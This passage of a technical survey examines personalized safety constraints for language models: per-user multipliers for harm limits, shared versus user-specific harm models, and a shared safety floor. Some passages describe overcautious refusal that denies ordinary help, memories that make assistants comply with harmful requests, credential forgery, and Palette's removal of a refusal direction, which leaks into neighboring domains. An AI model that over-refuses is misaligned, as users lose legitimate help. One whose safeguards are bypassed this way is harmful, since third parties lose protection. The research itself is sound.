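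The same paper offers a stricter alternative, which limits the average harm over the worst-off share α of cases, called the *conditional value at risk*. If this average is at most δ, the average over every group with a share of at least α is also at most δ. For Ana and Ben, α = 50% limits Ben's harm rate to 5%. Among a hundred users, α = 10% limits the average for any group of ten to 5%, but one user could still have a harm rate of 50% if the other nine had none. Limiting each user's rate to 5% requires α = 1%, which is the same as a per-user limit.

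The cap in the last row of the table is another compromise. Ben's multiplier of 4.22 is the sum of a shared 2.20 and an extra 2.02 that applies to him alone, because only he reaches the cap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a matching result for welfare, in which guaranteeing everyone a minimum level has the same solution as maximizing a weighted total with extra weight on the people who need protection.

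### What a shared multiplier costs the cautious

A developer could protect Ben by giving every user his multiplier. This would lower Ana's harm rate to 0.02%, but it could also make the answers to her other questions worse.

Suppose Ana asks a question with two safe answers. A cautious one has a harm score of −1, and a frank one has a score of −0.2 and a reward 2 points higher. The odds of the frank answer against the cautious one are exp(2 − 0.8λ). Holding the multipliers in the table fixed, these odds are 1.9 to 1 with Ana's own λ, so she gets the frank answer, which she prefers, 65% of the time. With Ben's λ the odds are only 0.2 to 1, and she gets it 17% of the time, though both answers are safe. The pooled λ of 4.10 is nearly as bad, at 22%.

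Some users need no penalty. Without one, a user who prefers the moderate plan by 3 points would get the crash diet 4.7% of the time, so this user's λ_u is zero. A pooled λ would still make this user's assistant more cautious.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in control problems where safety rules apply to every state of a system. With one multiplier for all states, a policy tends to be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

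A pooled limit can also arise by accident. The fixed-penalty method of Pandit and colleagues applies its penalty only when the average harm in a training batch exceeds d. If a batch mixes responses to Ana and Ben, safe responses to Ana can keep the average below d, so harmful responses to Ben go unpenalized. A developer who wants per-user limits has to compute the excess over d separately for each user.

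### Does constrained training carry over?

Constrained RLHF was built for one reward, and its guarantees rest on several assumptions that personal rewards could break.

#### A permitted policy for every user

The multiplier method requires at least one policy that satisfies the limit with some margin. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced SACPO, states this condition for several limits, and a single policy must satisfy all of them with a margin. If the policy takes the user's identity as an input, this amounts to a separate condition for each user.

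A user's reward doesn't appear in the harm limit, so a strong preference can raise λ_u but can't make the limit impossible to meet. The user's questions can make it impossible, because the reference model has fewer chances to answer safely when someone asks mostly about overdoses than when they ask about cooking.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how large λ must be as the harm limit nears the lowest score a model can reach. The method leaves the language model unchanged, samples 20 responses to each prompt and picks the one with the highest r − λc. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average harm score was −3.5 without any penalty. A limit of −4.00 required λ = 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.50 required 17.4. No λ met a limit of −5.00. If every user had to meet the same limit, users with riskier questions would need a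 larger λ, and for some no λ might work. A limit on the average across users hides such cases, because low harm scores from users with easy questions offset the high ones.

Latham and Moharrami give a check that a developer can run before training. It uses the policy that always chooses the answer with the best estimated score on the constrained quantity. If that policy meets the limit by more than the estimation error, a permitted policy exists. For a harm limit, the developer averages the harm scores of the least harmful answers to the user's own prompts. If the average is too high, raising λ_u won't help, and the developer has to add safer answers to those the model can give.

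If the limit were stated as an improvement over the reference model, which avoids the need for a fixed zero, a shared limit would require the same improvement for every user, even if their final rates of harm differed. Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses to 40% of one user's questions and 6% of another's. Cutting both rates by 5 percentage points leaves them at 35% and 1%.

#### Separate scores for liking and harm

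Constrained training treats r and c as separate and learns them from different labels. But a personal reward is learned from choices in which a user weighs everything together, including any dislike of harm. Lin and Brown note that there is no unique way to split such a reward into personal and shared parts.

Per-user multipliers handle rewards that already include a user's aversion to harm better than a fixed penalty does. Suppose a user would prefer the crash diet to the moderate plan by 2 points if both were equally safe, but the danger lowers their rating of it by 3 points. The learned reward gap is then −1, and λ_u = 0.97 is enough to meet the 5% limit. A fixed penalty of 4.10 counts the user's caution twice. Since λ_u responds only to measured harm, it doesn't matter whether the reward already contains some aversion to harm or even a preference for it.

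The two scores still overlap among safe answers. In Ana's example, frankness slightly raises c, so any positive λ_u makes her assistant less frank. A separate multiplier for Ana reduces this effect but does not remove it.

#### Preferences that stay put

A multiplier fits the reward the developer used to calculate it, but personal rewards change as the system collects more choices, even if the user's tastes stay the same.

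As before, the developer adds one invented choice of each response to the record. A user who always picks the crash diet then has a reward gap of 3.0 after 20 choices, and λ_u = 2.99 holds the harm rate at 5%. After 200 choices the gap is 5.3, and if the developer updates the reward but keeps the old multiplier, the harm rate rises to about a third. The developer therefore has to recalculate λ_u whenever r_u changes, before deploying the new policy.

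The user's questions can change too. A limit on Ben's average harm over last month's prompts does not cover a month when he asks almost entirely about dieting.

The convergence proofs cover one fixed problem at a time. Li and colleagues, for example, write the user's trade-offs as weights on several soft objectives and enforce other preferences as constraints. The user can choose the weights but cannot trade away a constraint, which is the right structure for a shared harm limit. But each new set of weights is a new problem with its own multipliers.

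#### Enough data for each user

A separate λ for each user is feasible even though few people make more than a few dozen choices, because a sparse record affects the harm limit less than it affects the reward. Training uses the learned reward whether or not it is accurate. If Ben's learned gap is 6 and his true gap is 4, the λ of 4.47 calculated from the learned gap still gives a harm rate of 5%. The error reduces Ben's enjoyment but doesn't loosen the limit, which depends on the harm model trained on everybody's labels.

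Much of the computation can also be reused. As with one-shot alignment, the best λ depends only on responses from the reference model and their scores. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated their λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To calibrate λ for another user on the same prompts, a developer could keep all 40,000 responses and their harm scores, compute the new user's rewards, and search again over one variable, λ. If personal rewards are a shared description of each response multiplied by a personal list of weights, as in Kang's analysis, computing the new rewards also takes little computation.

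Their theoretical bound on the error in λ is too loose to be useful here. One of its terms grows like exp(4(R + ΛC) / β) / √K, where R is the largest reward, C the largest harm score, Λ the largest λ in the search and K the number of responses per prompt. With R = 3, C = 1, Λ = 5 and β = 1, which are reasonable values for Ben, the exponential is about 80 trillion, far too large for any realistic K to offset. The actual error in his case is much smaller. With 20 reference responses to the wedding question, the estimate of λ is typically off by about 0.22, which puts the harm rate between 3.3% and 7.6%.

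Ben's questions differ from the common set of prompts, though, so a developer needs enough of Ben's questions to check the limit for him. If 59 independent questions produce no harmful response, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, the developer needs 299. Sampling many responses to the same ten questions doesn't reduce the number needed, because the uncertainty is about what Ben will ask next.

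When the developer runs the high-confidence test for many users, the number of responses needed per test grows much more slowly than the number of users. To be 90% confident that no user out of 1,000 receives a model that breaks the limit, the developer can run each test with a failure probability of 0.01% instead of 10%. The factor t in the upper bound then rises from 1.28 to 3.72, so each test needs about eight times as many responses for the same precision. For a million users, each test needs about 16 times as many.

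### Predicting multipliers and sharing them in groups

A new user has no learned reward from which to calculate λ_u. A developer could predict λ_u from what is known about the user, or share one λ among similar users.

Training with many multipliers is feasible. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate multiplier for each training example, so that each example has to meet its own requirement. The difficulty is predicting multipliers for cases outside the training data. The closest guide is the work by Zhang and colleagues, who train a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a λ for that state. Replacing the state with a description of a user gives a predictor of λ_u.

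They identify two ways such a network can go wrong. It can carry a high penalty over from a hazardous state to safe states that resemble it, and after the policy stops visiting a state, it can lose a penalty that is still needed there. For users, the first error would give Ben's multiplier to people who merely share his hobbies or his age. The second would affect a user who returns after a long absence.

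Their remedy has two parts. They add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which acts at once while the multiplier is still catching up. Then, instead of nudging the network's parameters in the direction of the violation, they calculate the value that each multiplier should have,

λ_target = max(λ + ρ × (excess harm), 0)

and train the network to output it. With λ = 3, ρ = 2 and an excess of 0.4, the target is 3.8. In their experiments, this was safer and earned more reward than earlier methods, and the multipliers stayed stable. Nobody seems to have tried it with users in place of states.

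Predictions of λ would have to be accurate, because an error of e multiplies the odds of the crash diet by exp(2e/β). At β = 1, a multiplier that is 0.5 too low raises a harm rate of 5% to 12.5%, and one that is 0.5 too high lowers it to 1.9%. At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, an error of 0.05 has the same effect. Low estimates do more damage than high ones, so it makes sense to aim high. For a single λ, Chittepu and colleagues suggest re-estimating it on many random resamples of the prompts and using a value near the top of the range. They offer this as a practical safeguard, without a proof.

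Sharing λ within a group reproduces the pooled problem on a smaller scale. If Ben is grouped with a user whose gap is 4, then under a joint limit of 5% he gets the crash diet 8.7% of the time and the other user gets it 1.3% of the time. This difference shrinks as the members' reward gaps on harmful responses become more similar, but users with similar ages or interests may have very different gaps.

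Setting λ by group may also be unfair. If the developer bases λ on the group's most extreme member, everyone else in the group gets vaguer answers because they resemble that person. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which compares ways to adapt a model's toxicity to individual users without retraining, warns that good average performance can hide disparities between demographic groups.

Predicting λ_u seems unnecessary for a user who already has a learned reward, since calculating it directly takes little more than rescoring stored responses. Prediction is most useful in a user's first days, but a cautious shared value would also work then.

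### Different limits for different people

Users can have different multipliers and still be held to the same standard. Ana's multiplier of 1.72 and Ben's of 4.47 produce the same harm rate. A user-specific limit d_u changes that user's harm rate. If Ana asks for a limit of 1% while Ben's stays at 5%, her multiplier rises to 2.55 and his doesn't change.

Training a new model for every value of the limit d would take a lot of compute. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that most constrained methods fix the limit during training and are hard to use with a different one afterwards. It proposes a single policy that takes the limit as an input.

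Some evidence that setting limits for each person can work comes from image generation. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) conditions an image model on a profile of the user's sensitivities. At the most permissive of its five levels, the model keeps a sensitive concept, and it removes more of the concept as the levels get stricter. Describing the user in the prompt worked less well, because some versions left self-harm imagery visible and others removed it for everybody. The trained model also adapted to users who were not in its training data, so it had learned a general relationship between profiles and limits.

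Lin and Brown analyze user-specific limits formally in an appendix to the work on crowd preferences described earlier. All users share one cost function c, which is never negative, and each user z judges a sequence of actions by total personal reward minus total cost. Such a user behaves like somebody who maximizes personal reward subject to

(expected total cost) ≤ ζ_z

where ζ_z is that user's own limit. Lin and Brown then ask what everybody agrees on. A strict user rejects whatever a lenient user rejects, and more besides, so the only limit common to all is the most lenient one, max ζ_z.

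This is a serious problem for inferring a safety limit from users' choices. Adding users can raise the maximum harm that any user tolerates but never lower it, so the consensus limit can only loosen as more users are included. A single user who tolerates any amount of harm removes the limit entirely.

Each user's limit, ζ_z, also reflects how strongly they want things, as well as any principle about harm, because every user in this formulation subtracts the same harm penalty. Suppose the penalty for the crash diet is 2 points higher than for the moderate plan. Ana prefers the diet by only 0.5 points, so she never picks it, and her limit is zero. Ben prefers it by 6 points, so he always picks it. His limit is the most lenient, and it permits everything he does. A harm limit that doesn't depend on how strongly users want things therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as labelers who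 judge harm separately or a rule the developer writes.

Users who tolerate different amounts of lesser harm all still avoid an act so harmful that no personal reward could make up for it. Lin and Brown call this *high-cost avoidance*, and their method of composing learned behaviors handles it without changes.

However, composition doesn't preserve limits on a total. Lin and Brown's counterexample has two steps and two behaviors. One behavior incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and the other a cost of 1 at the second, so each respects a total limit of 1. An agent that switches from the first behavior to the second after one step incurs a cost of 2. A chat assistant could exceed its limit in the same way if it were allowed one risky answer per conversation and changed styles halfway through. Requiring the agent to keep one behavior for the whole sequence solves the problem but makes it less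 able to adapt. Switching at intermediate intervals is a compromise between adapting and keeping to the limit. Lin and Brown describe this as a heuristic discussion and ran no experiments on it.

### Letting users tighten a limit but not loosen it

One response to the leniency problem is to let users lower the harm limit but not raise it. The developer sets a shared limit d, the user may state a personal limit, and the system applies the lower of the two. Extra caution mostly affects the user who asks for it, by making answers less useful, whereas less caution may expose other people to harm. Somebody planning harm also has the strongest reason to ask for less caution.

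This rule requires per-user limits. Suppose Ben and a second user, Carl, both have a gap of 6 and share a pooled limit of 5%. Each gets the crash diet 5% of the time. If Carl then asks for a limit of 1%, Ben's harm rate rises to 9%, because the pooled limit still allows an average of 5%.

*SafeCRS*, the recommender for films and games, comes close to a working example. It infers from a conversation what a user needs to avoid, using 20 traits for films, such as an aversion to gore or a fear of needles. Parental guides rate each film from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including violence and frightening scenes, and each trait has weights for these dimensions. A film's risk for a person with that trait is the weighted sum of its ratings, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the film contains a specific trigger, such as the death of an animal, the risk is set to 1 regardless of the ratings. The system treats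 any film above a threshold as unsafe for that person. It cut violations by up to 96.5% compared with the best recommender that ignored these needs.

These personal rules can only remove films from the list. Training doesn't use a separate multiplier for each user, so *SafeCRS* doesn't test whether such multipliers work. Its users differ in what harms them as well as in how much harm they accept, so one harm model may not fit everyone.

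The strongest objection to a one-way rule is that some professionals have legitimate requests that the general rules forbid. *Palette* (2026), a system for loosening safety behavior on demand for authorized users, distinguishes the requests that the general rules permit from those that are legitimate for a particular user. It calls requests in neither set universal harms. Some requests are generally fine but conflict with the user's own requirements, while others break the general rules but are legitimate because of the user's work. A one-way rule assumes that there are no requests of this last kind.

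If a clinician's authorization raised the veto threshold from 0 to 0.2 for the patient on a supervised fast, the veto would no longer block the frank answer. A shared upper threshold could still apply to everyone, with or without authorization. This arrangement is only as reliable as its credential checks, and attackers could try to get around the lower threshold by forging credentials.

Tightening the limit can also do harm. *Beyond a Global Norm* notes that overly permissive controls can weaken safeguards, while overly cautious ones can suppress dialect, words for identities, and speech that argues against abuse. A one-way rule also depends on the shared limit being strict enough, because the people most at risk may be the least likely to ask for a lower one, as with Ben, who wants the diet his assistant recommends.

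*ProSocialAlign* (2025) first removes harmful continuations with hard constraints, then steers by preference among those that remain. This veto means no user needs a multiplier, but the developer still has to choose whose threshold determines which continuations are removed.

### Experiments with several multipliers

No published experiment appears to have trained language models on different users' rewards with a shared harm model and a separate multiplier for each user. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of several multipliers. It uses one for each of four personality traits, in a single model for all users.

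The traits are resistance to flattery, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Training for one of them tends to damage others, much as training for helpfulness can damage safety. For each prompt, the data contain one good response and several bad ones, each of which fails on exactly one trait. This gives a separate DPO loss for each trait, and each loss has to stay below a tolerance ε. The total training loss weights trait i by 1 + λ_i, and each multiplier follows the update

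λ_i ← λ_i + 0.01 × (loss on trait i − ε)

within the range from 0 to 10. A trait that lags behind gets more weight, and one that is doing well returns to its ordinary weight of 1.

The table shows part of the results. Language-model judges gave the scores, which were then statistically corrected for how strict each judge is and how hard each question is. Higher scores are better, and the scale has no fixed maximum.

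| Model and method | Resists flattery | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 1.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 15.2 | −3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Safe RLHF | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, four multipliers | 14.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, equal weights | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
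| Llama-3-8B, Safe RLHF | 4.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, four multipliers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

With equal weights, both models became less trustworthy. The Safe RLHF version constrained two traits jointly and treated the other two as the objective. It did well on Qwen but poorly on two traits with Llama. Only the method with four multipliers scored positively on every trait with both models, though other methods beat it on individual traits.

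The results were sensitive to the settings, though the same defaults worked for both models without tuning. Before training, a DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.69, because the model is still identical to the reference model. A tolerance of 0.8 is already met at that point, so nothing pushes the multipliers up, and the scores for Qwen (13.5, −4.1, 3.2 and 1.8) were close to those with equal weights. A tolerance of 0 can never be met because the loss is always positive, so no multiplier can fall, and all four scores were at most 3.1. Raising the step size for the multipliers from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered resistance to flattery from 14.5 to −2.0.

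This is encouraging evidence for per-user limits, since it suggests that several multipliers can adjust at once in one network without any objective collapsing. But four traits are far fewer than thousands of users, and each trait had plenty of data. The constraints also apply to a training loss, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee any particular harm rate, and the study did not set a harm limit.

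*MOSAIC* (2026) remarks that research on differing preferences has paid little attention to differing safety requirements. It describes an earlier method, CoSA, which lets users specify a safety configuration that the model follows without retraining. These systems adapt what the model refuses, but they don't pair a personal reward with a shared limit.

The missing experiment could be run with existing methods. A developer could fit personal rewards for a few dozen people, including some who strongly prefer harmful answers, and train with the same harm model under a pooled limit and under per-user limits. The developer would then report the harm rate for the worst-off user, on that user's own prompts, and how much helpfulness the most cautious users lost. Based on the example of Ana and Ben, the two kinds of limit should give very different results, but that example has only two answers and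 an exact solution, and real users' rewards may differ less than Ana's and Ben's.

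## Whether one harm model fits every user

The harm limits so far give each response the same harm score for every user. Ana and Ben have different rewards and different multipliers, but the crash diet scores +1 for both. For some responses, a single score is a mistake. A recipe with peanuts is a good answer for most people but dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy.

### Harm to others, harm to the user and offense

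Philosophers of law face a similar problem when they ask what a state may forbid. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a short outline of the debate, lists four possible grounds: preventing harm to others, protecting people from themselves, preventing offense and enforcing morality. Nearly everyone accepts the first, while the rest are more controversial. Only the first three have clear counterparts in an assistant's answers.

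| Kind of harm | Example | What the verdict depends on | Can one model judge it without knowing the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Instructions for making a bomb | Mostly what the response contains | Usually |
| Harm to the user | The dangerous dose of a sleeping pill | The user's health, state of mind and situation | Only for the average user |
| Offense | A joke about a religion | The user's values and background | No |

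A harm model that sees only the prompt and the response can at best estimate an average:

c(x, y) = average of h(x, y, u) over the users u who would send x

where h(x, y, u) is the harm that follows if user u receives response y. For the worst harms to others, the average gives the right verdict. Suppose one person in a thousand who asks for bomb instructions would use them, and that the harm is +10,000 in that case and −1 otherwise. The average is about +9, so the model withholds the instructions from everyone and never has to guess who the dangerous person is.

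An average harm score can hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask about a sleeping pill is at risk of suicide, and the answer scores +10 for that person and −1 for the others. The average is −0.89, which counts as safe, so the person at risk gets the same answer as everybody else.

People differ so much in what offends them that an average rating is a poor guide to any one person's reaction. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. It was rated unsafe by 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters, so a single harm score can't match both groups' judgments.

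### The argument for a shared limit

The argument for one limit that binds every user has three premises:

1. Nearly everyone rejects some outcomes.
2. A model can recognize the responses that lead to them.
3. A user's liking for a response gives no license to cause such an outcome.

If all three are true, a developer can enforce the limit on those responses without consulting anyone's personal reward.

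#### Whether people agree

People who agree on a principle often disagree about how it applies to particular cases. The crowdworkers who labeled data for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that most alignment work relies on feedback from fewer than a hundred people, who follow guidelines written by a handful of developers.

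A shared limit doesn't need agreement on everything, though. Kirk and colleagues name incitement to genocide and child abuse material as things no user should be able to personalize a model toward, and the law already forbids both. For less obvious cases, a developer can measure agreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people whose gender, ethnicity and age are recorded. If 123 randomly chosen people all call a response unsafe, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 97.6% of the population would too. If only 23 people from one ethnic group are asked and they all agree, the developer can be equally confident only that at least 88% of that group would.

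The lynching conversation would fail this test, as would most disputes about taste, politics and religion. The premise therefore holds only for a narrow set of outcomes, and a developer who wants a broader limit needs a justification other than agreement.

#### Whether a model can recognize the harm

Tests that pair the same request with different people provide the best evidence against a harm model that ignores the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which contains 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous from a person with a particular profile. One is a question about how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer satisfies most people's curiosity, but it could help a person with depression attempt suicide. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy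 adult's.

The 18 models in the test saw the profile along with the request. On average they refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. Three of the models were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect harmful content and which are the closest thing in the test to a shared harm model. These three refused 4.4% to 5.8% of the dangerous requests and 5.6% to 13.5% of the harmless ones, so the profiles did not help them tell the two apart.

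U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe, although a careful answer with an offer of help may protect a depressed person better. Its use of criminal records in some profiles is also troubling. A model is supposed to refuse to advise a person with a record of arson on starting a fire quickly. Camping guides explain how to light a fire, so the refusal would prevent little harm and deny people ordinary help because of their past.

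In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how safety ratings change when the judge knows about the user. Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. Three leading models of 2025 answered general questions about health and money, and an automatic judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a user profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With profiles of highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

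The researchers then added one, three or five personal facts to the questions, either the ones people said they would mention or the ones professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap, so a developer can't count on users to supply the information a harm model needs. The researchers didn't validate their judge against a large set of human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

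The largest test of this kind is PENGUIN, from *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It has 14,000 scenarios, half drawn from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in seven areas such as health, relationships and money. Each scenario pairs a question with up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm. In one example, the user asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. Gentle reassurance suits a 27-year-old joking about work, but it could be fatal for a 19-year-old who is considering suicide.

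Six models answered each question with and without the facts. GPT-4o, which always saw the facts, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 when the models had the facts. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with human annotators' scores on 350 cases (r = 0.92).

The 43.2% is not a reduction in harm, because the score averages ratings of sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fits the user. A model that knows nothing about a person will do badly on fit even if its answer is harmless. A separate experiment that revealed one fact at a time gives better evidence about risk. The average score was 3.12 with no facts, 3.33 with the user's gender, and 3.97 with the user's mental health, so the facts that helped most were the ones related to danger.

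These tests weaken the premise for harm to the user, but they provide much less evidence about harm to others. They also don't rule out a shared harm model that takes facts about the user as input and applies the same standard to everyone. A pharmacist, for example, follows one rule for all customers, never to sell a drug to somebody who is allergic to it, and the rule gives different results for different people. With such a harm model, two people with the same medical history would get the same score for a response, even if one of them liked it more.

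Such a model needs a way to get the facts. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks users for them, choosing the most useful question each time and stopping once it has enough to answer safely. It raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77 with about 2.7 questions per user. Storing the facts also creates risks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which adapts a model to a person's measured values, warns that such profiles are sensitive data and that a system that can use them to personalize could also use them to persuade. Personal details can also make an assistant less cautious when they should make it more cautious. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues described at the start, harmless memories made assistants more willing to answer harmful requests.

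#### Whether liking counts

When only the user gets hurt, the user's wishes seem to matter a great deal. John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for doing so, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*. On this view, Ben may starve himself for a wedding if he chooses.

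Mill was writing about coercion, though, and an assistant that won't recommend the crash diet doesn't stop Ben from following it. This reply gets weaker if people come to depend on a few assistants for most of their information. A better reply is that a high reward doesn't mean Ben consented to the risk. His reward shows which of two answers he picked, perhaps because the crash diet promised faster results, but not whether he understood the danger. A developer who wants to respect Ben's freedom could let him ask for the diet explicitly after reading about the risks.

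When a response harms other people, even Ben's informed consent isn't enough to permit it, because they haven't given theirs. The premise therefore holds without qualification for harm to others. It holds in a weaker form for harm to the user, which an informed request might permit but a learned reward never does.

### Shared facts, personal weights

*SafeCRS*, the recommender for films and games, uses one shared model to serve people with different sensitivities. It rates a film's content the same way for everyone and changes only how much weight each kind of content gets for each person. Suppose a film rates 3 out of 3 for violence, 2 for frightening scenes and 0 for drugs. For a person averse to gore, with weights of 0.8 on violence and 0.2 on fright, the risk is (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2) / 3, or 0.93. For a person who only wants to avoid drug scenes, it is 0. The system treats 0.66 or more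 as unsafe, so it removes the film from the first person's list and keeps it on the second's.

This split makes the personal part easy to inspect and correct, since a user can say that violence doesn't bother them. It also means a language model doesn't have to judge every combination of person and film.

In conversations about films, 35.1% of the top five recommendations from GPT-5.2, the strongest system without *SafeCRS* training, conflicted with the user's sensitivities. The best *SafeCRS* model cut that to 1.2%, but its top ten included only 11.1% of the films that people had actually recommended, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had no instructions about sensitivities, so the comparison overstates the advantage of *SafeCRS* over a carefully prompted assistant. The remaining violations are unsurprising because training penalizes each unsafe film, more heavily near the top of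 the list, without ruling it out.

Human annotators judged fewer than 0.5% of the recommendations from two *SafeCRS* models unsafe. They found more problems in the data. In a check of 50 test cases, the sensitivity a language model had assigned to the user was appropriate 93.3% of the time, but only 74% of the supposedly safe reference films were suitable for someone with that sensitivity.

A weighted sum works well for films, because a viewer who dislikes gore will dislike it on any evening. It is harder to apply to advice. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, stresses that personal risk comes from the interaction between a user's characteristics and the situation. Information about a sedative dose may be harmless to a person with depression one week and dangerous the next.

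### Loosening the rules for professionals

Facts about a user can also make an otherwise forbidden answer appropriate. *Palette* gives the example of a question about a Nipah virus sample, which could be a security risk if a member of the public asks it but routine if a vaccine researcher does.

*Palette* relies on the fact that refusals correspond to a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. It searches for a direction whose removal stops refusals in the authorized domain while changing other behavior as little as possible. It then trains a small add-on to make that change for authorized requests and to reproduce the original activations for all others. The provider keeps the add-on on its own servers and loads it only after checking a user's credentials.

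The table gives the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused. Most of the requests are expert questions in three security fields, and the last column covers general harmful requests.

| Authorized domain | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemical | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biological | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
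| Cyber | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The add-ons almost completely eliminated refusals in the authorized domain. The share of correct answers there rose from 1–5% to 45–66%, so the model also gave useful information. But refusals fell in neighboring domains too. Authorizing a chemist cut refusals of biological questions by 18 percentage points.

*Palette* can also tighten a model's behavior. For a publisher serving Arab and Islamic readers, who wanted no content about alcohol or pork, the share of unwanted requests that Llama 2 7B handled correctly rose from 34.5% to 86.2%.

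*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024) uses written instructions for the same purpose. An authorized organization describes what it needs, and the provider reviews the description, edits it if necessary, and adds it to the model's instructions. A game studio, for example, may allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Ordinary users get only the adapted model and can't change the description.

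*Palette*'s formal definition of personalized safety sets no fixed limit for all users. The ideal model complies with a request exactly when the request is in the set that is legitimate for that user, so enlarging the set can permit even a request that *Palette* would otherwise call a universal harm. A fixed limit would need a separate list of prohibited requests that no authorization can change.

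### A shared floor with personal constraints

The simplest way to combine a shared limit with personal differences is to apply two vetoes. Let c(x, y) be the shared harm score and c_u(x, y) a personal one that reflects the user's health, sensitivities or stated wishes. The assistant may give only answers that pass both:

max(c(x, y), c_u(x, y)) ≤ 0

The personal reward r_u then chooses among the remaining answers. Because the system takes the larger of c and c_u, c_u can remove answers but never restore one that c has removed. A mistake in c_u can therefore make the assistant less useful or fail to protect the user, but it can't weaken the shared protection. Users also can't get an answer that c has removed by lying about their circumstances. So c_u can come from less reliable evidence, such as a guess based on a conversation, while c needs careful labels and testing.

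Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a system along these lines for AI agents. Users choose sets of rules, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly the agent should follow each on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate checker compares every plan with these rules and with a "universal ethical floor" that applies whatever the user chose. Watson and colleagues report up to 98.3% lower harm scores on standard tests, but these consist mainly of generally harmful requests, so they measure the effect of the floor more than that of the personal rules.

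Removing answers can cause harm. Suppose a person who fears needles has told the assistant never to mention them, and then asks what to do about a severe allergic reaction. The right answer is to use an adrenaline injector and call for help, but the personal rule would block it. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) distinguishes restrictions, which are things a model must not do, from requirements, which are things it must do. If the floor includes a requirement to give emergency advice, that requirement can take priority over c_u. The assistant still never gives an answer that c forbids.

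### A clinician's question

Suppose a hospital doctor asks how much zolpidem would be dangerous for an elderly patient who drinks heavily. The doctor gets the answer because it is safe for most people who would ask this, so it passes the shared floor, and no personal constraint blocks it. A user known to be suicidal would get a reply that offers support and leaves out the dose. With only a shared harm model, a developer would have to choose between protecting the suicidal user and informing the doctor. Moving dangers that depend on the user into the personal constraint c_u lets the shared floor be less strict for everyone else.

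Now suppose a toxicologist asks which combinations of common medicines can kill before any symptoms appear, because she wants to train emergency staff. Most people have no good use for this answer and a few would misuse it, so the floor blocks it. Personal constraints can't help her because they only remove answers. The developer can accept the refusal as the cost of a simple rule, or divide the shared limit into a fixed part and a default part:

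permitted answers = (outside the fixed limit) ∩ (allowed by default ∪ authorized) ∩ (within the user's own constraints)

The toxicologist's question then falls under a default that her hospital's authorization can lift, while instructions for a nerve agent stay forbidden to everyone. Authorization has to come from a credential check by the provider, not from a line in the assistant's memory that says she is a doctor or from a learned preference for frank answers. Given the leakage in *Palette*'s results, enforcing the fixed limit only through the model that the authorization loosens would also be risky. A separate check of the final answer against the fixed limit would catch some of what leaks.

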